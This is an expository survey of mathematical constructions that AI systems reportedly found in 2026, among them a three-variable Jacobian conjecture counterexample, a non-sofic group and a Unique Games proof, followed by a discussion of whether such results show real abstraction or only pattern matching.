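Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the method to two closely related questions, the number of unit distances in three-dimensional space and the fewest different distances that n points in the plane can have. In the unit distance problem, every suitable prime factor doubles the number of directions, however large the prime is. In the different distances problem, a prime factor of size p improves the count only by a factor of 1 + 1/p, which is about 1.01 for p = 101. The loss from using a larger field is about the same in both problems, and these small gains don't make up for it.

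## Other objects constructed by AI in 2026

Between July and December 2026, AI systems built more objects that settled famous questions. Experts thought that some took familiar ingredients further, others linked distant fields, and one was a new kind of construction. The most recent objects are harder to classify.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map sends each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches small volumes near each point. For example, the two-variable map (x, y) → (x, y + x²) slides each vertical line upwards without changing areas, and its determinant is 1 everywhere. The polynomial map (x, y) → (x, y − x²) undoes it. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a question Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939, was that every polynomial map whose determinant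 is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later worked on the elliptic curve records, announced a counterexample in three variables and credited it to Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A map with an inverse never sends two points to the same place, but this one sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is immediate. At the second, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and

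- A = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- B = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Changing the signs of x and y leaves A unchanged and reverses the signs of B and C, so the third point stays the same.

The determinant takes more work to check, because it has to be constant everywhere. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, gives a short calculation that David Speyer found four days after the announcement. Let u = 1 + xy, g = 2 − 3xy − x²z, w = gu, P = 4w − 3w² + 2g and Q = w² − w³ + gw. Some algebra shows that C = gx, B = P/C and A = Q/C². The map is therefore a composition of four steps, and its determinant is the product of theirs.

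| Step | Determinant |
|---|---|
| (x, y, z) → (x, g, u) | x³ |
| (x, g, u) → (x, g, w) | g |
| (x, g, w) → (C, P, Q) | 2g² |
| (C, P, Q) → (C, B, A) | 1/(gx)³ |

The product is 2. Listing the outputs as (A, B, C) instead of (C, B, A) reverses the sign, so the determinant is −2.

These steps have a geometric meaning, and Gao calls the mechanism "strikingly classical". The points (4w − 3w², w² − w³) trace a curve in the plane whose tangent at w has the direction (2, w), and (P, Q) is the point reached by moving along that tangent by an amount g. Three tangents pass through a typical point of the plane, if complex numbers are allowed, so three choices of g and w lead to the same (P, Q). Following tangents causes a fold only along the curve itself, where g = 0. Dividing by powers of gx pushes the fold to infinity, which leaves a map that never folds and still covers most points three times.

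What's new's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a blog post by Terence Tao, explains the same map through factorisation. A typical cubic polynomial in s and t is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear factor times a quadratic one. Each point (x, y, z) corresponds to the linear factor xs + (1 + xy)t. The three points above give t, s − t/2 and −(s + t/2), which apart from a sign are the three factors of

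s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

A small change to a cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it is clear which factor is singled out in nearby cubics. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why the set of allowed factorisations can be matched with ordinary three-dimensional space.

Both explanations came after the map, and nobody outside Anthropic knew how Claude had reached it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, who checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle, note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. Tao thought brute force highly unlikely to find such a map. A general map of degree seven has 360 coefficients, while its determinant has 1,329 coefficients that must all vanish. (Tao's post gives 1,299 and compares it with the 120 coefficients of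 a single polynomial, but the mismatch is large either way.)

An expert could have found the map without AI, at least with a hint. Van den Essen (2026), who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, rebuilt it using only elementary algebra in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The hint came from Stefan Maubach, who noticed that the coordinate C factorises as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). No coordinate of an invertible polynomial map can factorise, so any polynomial map with a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant and a coordinate that factorises is a counterexample.

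Van den Essen took x + x²y + x³z as the third coordinate and assumed that the other two contain z only to the first power. The determinant then has a z² part, a z part and a part without z. He required the first two parts to be zero and the third to be constant, making the simplest choice at each stage. This left one unknown number, which had to be −2/3. The result is Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled.

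The choices look natural in hindsight, but van den Essen made them knowing that a three-variable counterexample existed and what one of its coordinates looked like. The simplest suitable polynomial, x + x²y, can be part of a counterexample, which had seemed too much to hope for even with that knowledge.

Others have built on the idea. Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples the next day. Gao, with help from Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, extended the tangent construction to more dimensions and proved that some of the new maps are not just the old ones with unused coordinates added. The conjecture remains open in two variables.

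### Colourings without a one-colour triangle

On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions that an internal version of its Astra model had found. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then formalised the arguments in Lean. One result concerns a problem Erdős posed about colourings.

Every two of n points are joined by a line, and each line has one of k colours. The multicolour Ramsey number for triangles is the smallest n for which some triangle must have three sides of the same colour. For two colours it is 6. Five points are not enough, because colouring the sides of a pentagon red and its diagonals blue produces no such triangle.

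We can build larger colourings from this one. We label each of 25 points with a different pair of digits from 0 to 4. If the first digits of two points differ, we colour their line red or blue as in the pentagon. If they agree, we use the second digits in the same way, but with green and yellow. This gives 25 points with four colours and no one-colour triangle. Repeating the construction gives 5^(k/2) points with k colours, or about 2.24 times as many for each extra colour.

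Any fixed colouring can replace the pentagon, and a better one gives a larger growth factor. But the factor stays the same as k increases, so products of this type can give only exponential growth. OpenAI's construction gives faster growth than any exponential.

OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, a model-written account of the ten proofs, starts by explaining why fixed products could never settle the question. The construction glues together colourings with different palettes, using a recursive rule for the lines between them, and the growth factor itself increases.

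In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) says they had not necessarily expected to see the problem solved in their lifetime, but that the result was in the direction they had weakly expected. Gowers had once worked on an equivalent question, which asks how few triangle-free graphs can together contain every line between n points. Beating the exponential bound requires triangle-free graphs that need more and more colours to give joined points different colours, and Gowers had been looking for such graphs. So people already knew the method and what a better component would have to do, and the AI system supplied that component.

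### A group that permutations cannot imitate

Another of the ten results is the first known group that is not sofic. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite fragment of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes (Rényi Institute, 2026). For example, the whole numbers under addition are sofic. If 100 points are arranged around a circle and each number n rotates them by n places, adding numbers matches combining their rotations, and the numbers from −49 to 50 all give different rotations. Using more points extends this range.

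Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea of a sofic group in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss asked whether every countable group is sofic. For more than 25 years nobody knew of a non-sofic group. Gowers calls the question one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory, but doubts that many experts firmly believed that every group is sofic.

The proof relies on two earlier results about groups with a strong rigidity condition called property (T):

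1. Gábor Kun had shown that after negligible changes, permutation models of such a group break up into expanders, networks in which every part has many links to the rest.
2. Kun and Andreas Thom had shown that a good enough model on a single expander restricts any other group that commutes with the rigid one. Every finite fragment of that other group's multiplication table must fit exactly inside a finite group.

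Astra found a way to match the separate expanders and extract a single one, so that the second result applies. It then needed a group with both a rigid part and a commuting part that breaks the restriction.

For the commuting part, Astra used Thompson's group V, which rearranges infinite strings of 0s and 1s by changing how they begin. For example, one member of V swaps the openings 0 and 10 and leaves strings that start with 11 unchanged. V breaks the restriction, but groups like V almost never have property (T). Astra therefore used matrices whose entries come from the binary Leavitt algebra, a number system whose elements also act on binary strings. Groups of these matrices do have property (T). According to MathWorld, the final result is that the invertible elements of this algebra form a non-sofic group.

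In *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, Fournier-Facio (2026) calls this a clever choice. Two mathematicians had independently noticed the link between Leavitt algebras and Thompson's groups by 2004, but Fournier-Facio, who works on related groups, had not known about it before the announcement. Fournier-Facio does not think the link is the main novelty, though. On the evening of the announcement, Fournier-Facio posted a different non-sofic group that avoids Leavitt algebras and needs only Astra's key proposition and standard techniques.

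The new idea is therefore the proposition itself. Fournier-Facio thinks experts who knew Kun and Thom's work could probably have proved it but might not have thought to state it, because there are countless ways to strengthen the earlier theorem and many are false or useless. Others have already built on the proposition. On 7 August Kun and Thom published a more robust construction, and MathWorld reports another example, by Sandhu and Thom, that comes from a finite complex of triangles.

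OpenAI's October release produced a non-sofic group by another route, a counterexample to a conjecture of Irving Kaplansky. He conjectured that if a and b are sums of group elements, with coefficients from a field, and ab = 1, then ba = 1. This can fail for other kinds of operation. For example, adding a 0 to the front of an infinite string and then deleting the first symbol leaves the string unchanged, but doing these in the opposite order can change it. Gábor Elek and Endre Szabó had proved the conjecture for sofic groups, so a group that violates it cannot be sofic. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of new techniques in the October release, lists such a group, with a Lean proof.

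The same catalogue describes a counterexample to Kaplansky's zero-divisor conjecture, which states that for certain groups, two non-zero sums of group elements never multiply to zero. The counterexample uses finite geometry. The smallest projective plane has seven points and seven lines of three points each, and any two lines share exactly one point, so the overlaps are always odd. The proof labels elements with sets that overlap in this way and links terms of the expanded product. Every term then has an odd number of links. A finite graph in which every point has an odd number of links must have an even number of points, so the terms cancel in pairs when 1 + 1 = 0.

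### The construction behind the Unique Games Conjecture

In a unique game, each variable takes one of k labels, and each constraint links two variables so that the label of one determines the label of the other. For example, x, y and z might each take the label 0, 1 or 2, with the constraints y − x = 1, z − y = 1 and z − x = 1 modulo 3. The first two imply z − x = 2, so at most two of the three constraints can hold at once.

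A computer can quickly tell whether all the constraints can hold at once, because choosing one variable's label forces the labels of all the variables connected to it. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes very hard if a few constraints may fail. His conjecture is that for every small ε, there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can hold from games where at most a fraction ε can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

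Many results depended on the conjecture. One concerns choosing as few points of a graph as possible so that every line touches a chosen point. The simple method of repeatedly finding an untouched line and choosing both its ends never uses more than twice the minimum number of points. Khot and Oded Regev had shown that if the conjecture holds, guaranteeing at most 1.99 times the minimum is NP-hard.

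On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. The new object is a procedure that turns any instance of a known hard problem into a unique game. If the instance has a solution, almost all the game's constraints can hold at once, and if it has none, hardly any can. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

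Moshkovitz's verdict carries weight because an older method was available to extend. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of a weaker statement, in which about half of the constraints can hold in the good case. The verdict is still one expert's early judgement, but it is the strongest claim of novelty a specialist has made for any of these objects.

### A fluid, polyhedra, an algorithm and an operator

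The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity of a fluid changes. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can develop an infinite velocity in finite time. A much simpler equation shows how this could happen. If a speed v changes at the rate v² − v, the first term makes it grow and the second acts like friction. Starting from v = 1/2, friction dominates and the speed decays toward zero. Starting from v = 2, the speed becomes infinite at time log 2, or about 0.69.

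In September 2026 OpenAI announced a fluid flow that breaks down in finite time. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced one that breaks down without external force. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, calls the November result the stronger one. Pagel compares the AI systems behind such results to a research team that divides a problem into smaller claims, runs many attempts in parallel and drops those that fail, while a mathematician frames the question and guides the work. On that account, the systems do more than brute-force search, but it remains unclear how much the flows differ from earlier ones.

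Two results from 24 November concern linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of a linear quantity, such as profit, under linear limits. The points that satisfy the limits form a polyhedron, and if there is a best value, it normally occurs at a corner. The classic simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges, so it needs at least as many steps as the shortest path to a best corner.

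In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that on a polyhedron with n sides in d dimensions, it never takes more than n − d steps along the edges to get from one corner to another. A cube has six sides in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three steps apart. Francisco Santos refuted the conjecture in 2010 with an example in 43 dimensions that has 86 sides and needs at least 44 steps. This exceeded Hirsch's limit by only one step, so the number of steps might still never exceed some fixed polynomial in n and d. OpenAI's system refuted this weaker version with polyhedra whose corners can be much further apart, and Lean verified the proof.

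The other result is an algorithm for linear programming. Efficient methods have existed since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps they take depends on how many digits the problem's numbers have. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, so its step count depends only on the numbers of variables and limits. Since the first result shows that some corners are very far apart, the algorithm cannot be a version of the simplex method that starts at an arbitrary corner and walks along the edges.

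In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), Sophie Huiberts called these the two big open problems in optimization. Her description concerns how important the questions were, not how original the answers are. The polyhedra continue a line of work that Santos opened, but they count as an extension of a known method only if they grow out of the same kind of example he used.

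The last object is an operator, a rule that turns one infinite list of complex numbers into another. The lists are those whose entries' squared sizes have a finite sum, and together they form a Hilbert space. The operator must be linear, and it must be bounded, meaning that it cannot stretch any list by more than some fixed factor. A subspace is a collection of lists that contains all sums and multiples of its members. The invariant subspace problem is whether every such operator maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only the zero list.

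For finite lists of at least two numbers the answer is yes, because every such operator has a direction that it only rescales. An operator on infinite lists may have no such direction. The shift, which turns (a, b, c, …) into (0, a, b, c, …), has none, but it still maps every list that begins with 0 to a list that begins with 0.

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no invariant subspace of this kind. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed proof checkers. Per Enflo and Charles Read built similar operators on other infinite-dimensional spaces in the 1970s and 1980s, so this kind of object is not new. Because the paper is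 so short, specialists should soon be able to tell whether Claude adapted those constructions or found a different one.

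## The objection that the outputs are shallow patterns without abstraction

Some critics accept that AI systems have found correct new objects but deny that this makes the results original mathematics. Their argument starts from the same idea as Liang and colleagues' phrase "relatively shallow pattern recognition", and runs as follows:

1. Generative models learn only statistical regularities in their training data.
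2. A statistical regularity is not a concept.
3. Original mathematics needs new concepts.
4. Therefore what the models produce is not original mathematics.

The premise that models are trained only to predict text was closer to the truth a few years ago. Ordinary training on text rewards a model for predicting what people would write next, but developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Yang-Hui He counts among the causes of the rapid progress in 2026. In this method, a program such as Lean checks each answer and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones, so a passage that only sounds like a proof gets no reward.

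Only some regularities amount to concepts. A model might learn that "41" often follows "n² + n +", which is a fact about text, or that an odd number times an odd number is odd, which is a rule it can use on numbers that appear in no text. Because both can be learned from examples, telling them apart requires testing the model on unfamiliar cases.

The demand for new concepts is too strong as it stands. Elkies refuted Euler's conjecture for fourth powers with the existing theory of elliptic curves, and few people would call that unoriginal. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a spectrum that starts with a model reproducing a published solution. Further along, the model recombines known techniques in ways that "can amount to legitimate research-level mathematics", as the unit distance disproof did. The objection therefore has to be about a rarer kind of originality, forming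 a new general idea, as Galois did with groups.

### School problems with an extra clause

In 2024 the best evidence for the objection came from word problems for schoolchildren. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of such problems, and tested 25 models on 50 new versions of each, made by changing the names and numbers. Changing the numbers hurt scores more than changing the names. On the original questions, 21 of the models scored above the middle of their range for the new versions, which suggests that some of the originals had leaked into the training data.

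Scores also differed between the 50 sets of new questions, by more than 12 percentage points for one model. Mirzadeh and colleagues read this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone can produce such a spread. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on 50 sets of 100 questions will typically range from about 71 to 89. Such a model is unreliable, but it may still understand the method, just as a pupil who understands it can make careless mistakes.

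Another of their experiments, which is harder to explain away, added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this cut one model's score by more than 65%. Seeing eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question made no real difference for most of the models.

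Mirzadeh and colleagues convincingly suggest that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data, where a remark about five items usually calls for a subtraction. However, they define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and say that novelty separates it from memorisation. The systems that have since settled open problems meet that definition, because there was no solution to memorise.

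### FrontierMath from 2% to 98%

Low scores on FrontierMath gave critics a second argument. This benchmark consists of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps nearly all of them private. When it launched in late 2024, the best models solved about 2%. By September 2025 the best score on the main set was still just under 25%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

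Epoch AI added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, in 2025. He, who helped write them, says the answer to each had to be a single exact number, usually too long to guess. One public sample has an answer of some seventy digits. Scores on Tier 4 rose quickly:

| Date | System | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 2% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 19% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% |
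| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 98% |

The Grok and Gemini scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the third from *AI co-mathematician* (2026), and the last from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI's standard test stops a model after a million tokens, while the AI co-mathematician had no such limit, and GPT-6 Astra took a revised version of the test. OpenAI also funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. These differences are too small to explain a rise from 2% to 98%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported on 12 September that AI had by then solved every Tier 4 problem at least once.

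A correct final answer does not prove that the reasoning behind it was sound. A model can work out small cases, find a formula that fits them, and use it without deriving it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence* raises this kind of doubt about benchmarks in general. The doubt does not apply to a complete proof that Lean has checked.

The scores are also weak evidence of how well AI handles open questions. He concludes that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time, but the people who wrote the Tier 4 problems already knew the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026. Each model had $300 per problem and had to produce a Lean proof or disproof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none. People had not solved any of them either, so these results are evidence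 that the problems are hard rather than that the models cannot reason.

### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

A more careful version of the objection grants most of these achievements. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, uses a classification of inferences by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce explained it with a bag of beans:

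- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans come from it, so these beans are white.
- **Induction** infers a rule from cases. These beans come from this bag, and they are white, so perhaps all the beans in the bag are white.
- **Abduction** proposes an explanation. These beans are white, and all the beans in that bag are white, so perhaps these came from that bag.

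Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to explain a surprising result as abduction. On this account, language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but they are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that produces new axioms.

The evidence is a case study of Einstein's general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, almost no measurements suggested that a new theory of gravity was needed. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and the one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct, and might have added the planet rather than changed the theory. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it starts from axioms, and the axioms were missing.

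Einstein arrived at general relativity through thought experiments. A person falling from a roof feels no gravity. A physicist in a box that accelerates through empty space sees dropped objects hit the floor exactly as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region. Zahavy thinks that a model given this principle and Einstein's other assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, including the correct orbit of Mercury, but that it could not have come up with the principle because it has no physical experience to draw on. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems a "world model", a simulated environment in which they can act and see what happens.

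The history shows that fitting measurements was not enough, but it does not rule out that a language model could have made Einstein's step, because such a model also learns from texts. In 1907 those texts would have included Maxwell's equations, Ernst Mach's criticism of Newton, and the unexplained fact that objects of every mass fall at the same rate, which is the material Einstein started from. Whether imagining a fall requires a body is an open question, and Zahavy reports no experiment on it.

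Zahavy also accepts that the ARC-AGI puzzles test the logical part of abduction, because the solver has to infer a hidden rule from a few examples. In the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, the solver learns the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, which is closer to the thinking by doing that Zahavy finds missing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

### Whether the argument carries over to mathematics

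Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences in the last paragraph, adding that mathematics also needs abductive jumps but that the thing to simulate there is "the abstract landscape of formal systems".

The argument that abstraction requires sensory experience is much weaker for mathematics, because a mathematician's experience consists largely of examples and calculations, and a model can produce those by running a program. The physicist Michael Douglas calls mathematical data, which contain no measurement errors, "Platonic data". In the 1790s the teenage Gauss studied tables of primes and saw that the number of primes up to x is about x/log x. For x = 1,000,000 the formula gives about 72,400, and the true number is 78,498. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896 that the ratio of the true number to the formula's value approaches 1 as x grows.

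The unit distance problem also lacked an error signal. Erdős's grid beats the new construction on any set small enough for a computer to store, so all the available data supported his conjecture, as it had supported Newton's theory. The model still found a counterexample by reasoning about number fields.

But the model worked with existing definitions and axioms, so it did not make the kind of jump Zahavy has in mind. Lobachevsky's decision to drop the axiom about parallel lines would be a closer match in mathematics. Zahavy's argument gives no strong reason to think an AI system could not do this, but none of the 2026 results described so far is an example.

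### Experiments on abduction

Experiments have found that language models are worse at abduction than at some other kinds of reasoning. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on simple logical arguments and found that they were generally worse at supplying a hypothesis than at drawing a conclusion. *Wiring the 'Why'*, an April 2026 survey, describes abductive reasoning in language models as still at an early stage.

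The experiment closest to mathematics is Elenchos, published in July 2026 in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann). A model gets a formal system and a second version whose rules may have been altered. One of the systems used in the experiment is the lambda calculus, a small set of rules for building functions and applying them. The model has to decide whether any rules have changed and, if so, which ones.

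A faulty calculator shows why the second task is harder. Suppose it gives 7 + 0 = 0. At least two explanations fit: adding 0 always gives 0 while other sums are correct, or the calculator multiplies when it should add. Trying 7 + 1 would distinguish them, because the answer is 8 under the first explanation and 7 under the second, whereas 2 + 2 gives 4 under both. Finding the cause therefore requires thinking of several explanations and choosing a test that separates them.

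The models often noticed that a system had changed but struggled to say how. When several changes interacted, they frequently found only some of them. Allowing more reasoning helped only modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call that finding preliminary. These results support Zahavy's side better than the relativity example does, because the test measures abduction where bodily experience is irrelevant. They don't show that the models are "structurally incapable", since the models sometimes succeeded. The task was also to recover hidden rules that people had invented, not to create fruitful new ones.

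*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models on 27 sets of problems, from medical diagnosis to computer failures. In one task, the models received evidence about a cyberattack in four to six instalments and named the likely attacker after each, but they rarely changed their first guess. Writing out their reasoning often made the models worse at proposing open-ended hypotheses.

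These findings apply only loosely to the systems that do research mathematics. Salimi and colleagues turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning for the tasks where evidence arrived in stages. Their models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, but not GPT-6 Astra. By contrast, OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning on the unit distance problem describes many ideas that the model tried and dropped. However, that summary is an edited account of one success, while the benchmark also counted failures.

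### New definitions as a test of abstraction

If the dispute is about concepts, it makes sense to look at definitions. A definition introduces a short term for a longer phrase, and the phrase can always replace the term. For example, "There are infinitely many primes" means that for every positive whole number n there is a larger number m such that, whenever two positive whole numbers multiply to give m, one of them is 1. Mathematicians introduce the word "prime" because this condition on m comes up repeatedly.

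Good definitions are hard to train for because Lean rejects a wrong proof but accepts any well-formed definition, however pointless. A system that learns from verifiable rewards therefore gets no direct signal that one concept is better than another. It could get an indirect signal, since a useful definition makes later proofs shorter or easier to find. A researcher could give a system a collection of theorems to prove with and without a new definition, and compare how many it proves with the same amount of compute.

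Writing many definitions is not by itself evidence of abstraction. According to He, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to about fourteen million lines of Lean. A project like that needs many formal definitions, but they mainly express concepts that people already had.

There are few recorded cases of people using a concept that a machine introduced. AM arrived at the primes, which had been known since antiquity, and HR arrived at a type of number that Cooper and Kennedy had already studied. In the knot research, a network helped identify three important quantities, but Lackenby combined them into the natural slope. HypothesiX defined its own function, B(Q, x), but its conjecture about the function was false.

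The best candidate for abstraction from 2026 is the proposition behind the first non-sofic group. In Fournier-Facio's view, the hard part was thinking to state it. Choosing which statement to prove, among countless similar ones, takes some of the same judgement as choosing a definition. The reduction behind the Unique Games Conjecture is another candidate, since Moshkovitz called the construction completely new. Neither is a general concept that people have applied across several fields, but it would be surprising if either were one yet, because mathematicians took decades to see how much groups could do.

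*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts a "checklist model", in which progress means solving problems people have already singled out, with an open-ended model, in which the purposes of mathematics also change. Nearly all the evidence about AI fits the checklist model, because people supplied the questions. Kasirzadeh reports that some colleagues think AI will never be creative enough to found new fields. Kasirzadeh is more neutral, and argues that solving open problems already takes creativity, so larger steps could build up from smaller ones.

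### Looking for structure inside the models

Some critics would not accept any output as evidence of abstraction. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that a language model may appear to reason abductively because it learned from texts in which people did so. On their view, the model produces plausible text from learned associations without reasoning abductively.

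Learning from human text does not settle whether a model can reason abstractly, since people also learn to reason partly from other people's writing. If a model has the associations but not the structure, it should differ from a model that has both, either in its answers to unfamiliar questions or in the workings of its network.

Correct new objects can be indirect evidence of structure, because some are too rare to find by chance. Among the open problems that AI systems have solved for Epoch AI, alone or with people, He singles out the construction of a polynomial whose Galois group is the Mathieu group M₂₃. This group contains 10,200,960 rearrangements of the polynomial's 23 solutions, while the group of a typical polynomial of degree 23 contains all of the more than 10²² possible rearrangements. A random search would essentially never find a polynomial with the group M₂₃. The successful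 method must have used structure in the problem, but that structure could have come from the published literature, the software or a human partner's advice as well as from the model.

Researchers can look for abstraction directly in small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it got those sums right and did badly on the rest, as a system that had memorised them would. After much longer training, it got nearly all the others right too.

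Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was doing. It turned each number into an angle, added the angles and read off the result, much as a clock does. On a clock face, 5 o'clock is at 150° and nine hours is a turn of 270°. Together they make 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network combined its angles with the formula

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

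The network failed when the researchers removed the parts of the calculation that used these angles, but it still worked when they removed the other parts. Nobody had programmed the method in, and it gave correct answers to sums the network had never seen. This is a counterexample to the claim that statistical training can produce only shallow regularities, although the concept itself was old.

Other networks are much closer to what the critics describe. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several ordinary language models do arithmetic and found a large collection of rules of thumb instead of a single method. For example, some parts of a model responded whenever the answer fell within a certain range.

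The Kazhdan–Lusztig work by Davies and colleagues is the closest of these examples to research mathematics, because the structure their network learned from unlabelled graphs led mathematicians to a new formula.

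## How to tell many attempts from good judgement

A system that has learned real structure may still need thousands of attempts to solve a hard problem, while one with a good sense of which approaches to try may need only a few. The finished proof can look the same in both cases. Timothy Gowers, who leads a group in Cambridge working on automatic theorem proving, discussed how to tell them apart in his May 2026 comments on the unit distance result and again in his August blog post.

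### What counts as finding an example

By August, nearly all the most famous results from language models were counterexamples, including those to the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. Gowers doubts that this is because models are good at proving statements of the form "there exists an object such that …", since you can't tell much from a statement's logical form about the work needed to prove it.

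Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that there is a number N such that every odd number from N upwards is a sum of three primes, as 21 = 3 + 7 + 11 is. N therefore refutes the claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, but nobody would call it a counterexample. The hard part of the proof is showing that three primes add up to a given number, and finding N is a minor part.

A theorem that Efim Gluskin proved in 1981 has almost the same logical form, yet mathematicians regard it as an example. It concerns ways of measuring length in n dimensions. Each way of measuring length corresponds to a convex shape, symmetric about its centre, that consists of the points of length at most 1. For ordinary length, the shape is a ball. To compare two shapes, mathematicians stretch, rotate or shear the first so that it fits inside the second, then enlarge it until it contains the second. The distance between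 the shapes is the smallest enlargement factor that works for any such fit.

Fritz John had shown that every such shape is within distance √n of the ball, so any two are within √n × √n = n of each other. Nobody knew whether any pair came close to n. Even the n-dimensional cube and octahedron, which look very different, are only about √n apart. Gluskin built pairs from random points and showed that they are very likely to be at least cn apart, for some fixed c > 0. Getting the dimension right is easy here, and the whole difficulty is finding shapes that are far apart.

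Gowers adds that people search for objects even when they are proving theorems, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work or an intermediate property that links the assumptions to the conclusion. So if models are better at finding examples, the reason is more likely to be how they search.

### Eight ways to find an example

Gowers is confident that language models have two strengths, which are that they know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to fail many times. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) also says that a key ingredient is the models' ability to take in all past work, which no person can do. Goldberg reports that a short prompt telling a model to solve a problem, check its results and not give up is now enough to solve some research problems, including some that Goldberg had failed to solve.

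Gowers lists eight ways to find an example and suggests which suit these strengths. Most of the illustrations in the table are not his.

| Method | Illustration | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Try off-the-shelf examples | Test a claim about voting rules on majority vote and on dictatorship | Breadth and speed |
| Combine standard examples by standard methods | Combine two pentagon colourings into a colouring of 25 points | Gowers does not say |
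| Leave the object unspecified, start the proof, and collect the conditions the object must meet | Van den Essen's reconstruction of the Jacobian counterexample | Sense of direction |
| Try to prove the opposite | Find a lemma that the proof would need, then look for an object that breaks the lemma | Sense of direction |
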